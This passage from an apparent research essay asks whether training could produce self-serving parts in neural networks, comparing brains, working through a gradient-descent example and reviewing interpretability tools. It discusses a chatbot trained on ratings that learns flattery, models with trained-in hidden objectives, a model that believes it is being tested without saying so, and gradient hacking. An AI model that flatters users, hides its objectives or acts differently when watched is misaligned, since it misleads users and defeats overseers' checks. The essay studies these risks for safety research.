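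In all five cases, the division arises because it helps the whole. These cases give us reason to expect goal-pursuing parts, such as a hunger circuit that gains only when the animal eats, but not self-serving ones.

Kidd is also tentative about whether brains have subagents, or whether the concept is useful. A commenter on the essay points out that a person can seem divided because the same future looks attractive when they think about one aspect of it and unattractive when they think about another. Kidd suggests testing networks by withholding a crucial fact until the last layer and checking whether the earlier layers had prepared a separate plan for each possibility. Separate plans would be evidence for the division, but the experimenter would still have to show that either plan came from a part with a goal.

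### Where brains and networks differ

Brains may have avoided self-serving parts because of safeguards that evolved over hundreds of millions of years, such as value systems and neurons that do not divide. The reassuring argument assumes a different reason, that competition rarely produces such parts. A trained network has safeguards only if its engineers provide them, and engineers have been training very large networks for only a few years.

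On the other hand, networks have much better credit assignment, because gradient descent computes a signal for every weight, whereas the evidence for tailored signals in brains covers only some neurons and synapses. If brains have mostly avoided self-serving parts despite having cruder signals, that is some reason to think networks can too. The two differences have opposing effects, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

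In both brains and trained networks, a small early lead can grow. One axon can take over a muscle fibre, and one expert in a language model can come to receive most of the tokens. Neither needs a goal for this to happen, so finding another example in a network would not support the argument that networks contain self-serving parts.

Another difference is how much a learner influences its own training. Byrnes (2020), in *Mesa-Optimizers vs “Steered Optimizers”*, distinguishes two arrangements. In the first, a process such as gradient descent runs an algorithm for a while, scores it and then changes it. In the second, a single learner runs continuously while a separate system steers it with rewards, which is how Byrnes thinks deeper regions of the brain steer the cortex. The second kind of learner can foresee how a reward would change it and avoid that reward, like the father in the earlier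 example who refuses an addictive drug.

Pope's argument depends on a circuit being able to secure its own use by leading the person into suitable situations. Circuits in a network that learns to predict a fixed collection of text cannot do this, because the network's predictions do not affect which text comes next. The comparison with brains is closer when engineers later train the network by letting it act and rewarding the results, because its actions then affect what it learns from.

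### What one training step does to a harmful part

These comparisons are loose, but one can calculate directly what gradient descent does to a harmful part. Suppose the rest of a network already gives the right answer, 1, and one more part adds something to it. The output is

y = 1 + a × h

where h is the part's activity and a is the weight that connects it to the output. The target is 1, so anything the part adds is a mistake. If h = 1 and a = 0.5, the output is 1.5. Taking the error as half the squared difference gives

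E = ½ × (y − 1)<sup>2</sup> = ½ × 0.5<sup>2</sup> = 0.125

The slope of the error with respect to a is (y − 1) × h, which is 0.5. With a step size of 1, the new value of a is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and the part no longer affects the output. Real step sizes are much smaller, so this would take many steps, but each would push a in the same direction. Training would also adjust the weights that produce h to lower h.

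Suppose that h = 0 on all the training data. The output is 1, the error is 0 and the slope is 0, so a stays at 0.5. If a later input makes h equal to 1, the output will be 1.5. Gradient descent therefore weakens a part that does harm during training, but doesn't change one that has no effect during training.

This undermines the parallel with Pope's argument. If a brain removes idle circuits, a circuit that causes its own use has an advantage over an idle one. In the example, the idle part keeps its weight without doing anything, so it would gain nothing by becoming active. Many engineers add weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If each step took off 0.01%, an idle weight would lose half its strength in about 6,900 steps. But use alone would not protect it, because only a gradient counteracts the decay, and the gradient strengthens a weight only when that reduces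 the error.

Millidge argued more generally in *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (Conjecture, 2023) that gradient descent leaves little room for trade between subnetworks, because it changes each weight according to that weight's own effect on the error.

### Parts that help more than they harm

The example does not show that training removes the harmful effects of a part that is useful overall. Suppose instead that the output is a × h, with h = 1 throughout, and the target is 1 on nine examples out of ten and 0 on the tenth. The average squared error is lowest when a = 0.9, so training keeps the part strong even though the output on the tenth example is then 0.9 instead of 0. This harm will remain unless the network can distinguish the tenth kind of example from the others, in which case training may eventually make the part inactive there.

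Such a part is still not self-serving. It lasts because of the nine examples it helps with, and the harm weakens it. Without the harm, its strength a would rise to 1.

The more serious gap is harm that the training signal does not measure. Suppose people rate a chatbot's answers and tend to prefer flattering ones. Training will strengthen whatever part of the network produces flattery, even if users end up worse informed. A drug habit grows stronger in a similar way, because the signal that reinforces it no longer matches what is good for the whole person. The network has improved as measured by the ratings but now serves users' interests less well. Because the harmful behaviour is what strengthened the part, someone who judges by users' interests could reasonably call the part self-serving. Precise credit assignment does not prevent this, because it identifies more accurately which weights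 produce the flattery and strengthens them.

### How well researchers could find such a part

A part that is inactive on all the training data may well be inactive in ordinary tests too. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, worked out when experiments can settle a claim about a network's inner workings. If the researchers accept a probability α of wrongly confirming the claim, they need on average at least

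ln(1/α)/D

experiments. D is the amount of information that each experiment provides, on average, for telling the network apart from the most similar one for which the claim is false. With α at 5% and D at 0.01, that is about 300 experiments. In the earlier example, a network with a = 0.5 and one with a = 0 behave identically whenever h = 0. For tests of that kind D is zero, so no number of them could reveal the difference. A researcher who can reach into the network and set h to 1 would see it immediately.

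Researchers also need to look inside each network because a circuit they find in one may not exist in another trained the same way. One study examined ten training runs of one language model that differed only in their random seeds. Networks with similar accuracy did the same task with one, two or at least three attention heads.

When researchers know what to look for, the methods work fairly well. In models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, He and colleagues specified 223 claims about circuits in advance, for example that a circuit for recalling facts consists of exactly three heads, and confirmed 220 of them. The shortcut of estimating the answer from only 100 prompts was less reliable, and led them to accept false claims close to the threshold 38% of the time. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) reports a different source of error in methods that learn which part of a network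 carries a concept. Copying the chosen part from one input to another often changed the output more than copying the whole state that contained it. Most of the excess came from the method's objective, so a researcher using such a method could overestimate how much influence a suspicious part has.

An unknown part is much harder to find. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) warns that current methods explain only a fraction of a model's behaviour. In its hypothetical example, a team examines 30% of a network's computations and finds no circuit for deception. Suppose there was a 50% chance beforehand that the network contained a self-serving part. Suppose also that the part was equally likely to be anywhere in the network, and that the team would certainly recognise it if they examined it. Finding nothing would lower the chance only to about 41%.

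Larger models make the search harder. According to Barez and colleagues, building one of the more detailed tools for a model with 9 billion parameters can take thousands of hours of processor time. In mixture-of-experts models, changing the activity in one layer can change which experts the later layers use, so it is hard to isolate what the original activity did.

Researchers disagree about how much of a large model they already understand. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire argues, as a working hypothesis, that most individual neurons are now understandable, even in models with trillions of parameters. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, quotes Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who put the share of the best models' inner workings that anyone understands at less than 0.01%. Both claims could be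 true, since knowing what each neuron responds to does not explain how billions of connections work together, and a self-serving part could consist entirely of neurons that each look harmless.

Two leading interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain networks completely. Google DeepMind's team announced its change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). In December 2026, Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* described a similar shift at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, towards work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that a model's written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, test and deploy methods that monitor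 a model's internal activity directly.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for reading this activity. One copy of a language model learns to describe its internal activity in words, and a second copy learns to reconstruct the activity from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but its output did not mention this. Automated investigators were also better at working out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model when they had the tool. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction, which does not guarantee that the descriptions are true. Barez and colleagues report that a related tool gave automated investigators no clear advantage.

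Tests with deliberately misaligned models are a limited guide to self-serving parts that arise by themselves. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (March 2025) describes an exercise in which teams tried to discover a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. A team that could only send the model messages failed. The most effective methods included searching the training data and examining the model's internal features, but the objective came from documents written for the purpose, which made its origin easier to trace. A self-serving part that arose in ordinary training might not come from such documents, and nobody would know beforehand that it was there.

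Current tools could therefore help confirm a suspected part, especially if researchers knew how to activate it, but a search that found nothing would be weak evidence that a large model had none. Finding a harmful part would not show that it was self-serving. To test that, researchers would need to return to a copy of the network from earlier in training, block the harmful behaviour, and continue training to see whether the part weakened. Gibson and colleagues slowed one circuit to see whether its rival would win, which shows that this kind of intervention is practical in small transformers. Repeating the training of the largest models would be extremely expensive, so small networks are the best place to begin.
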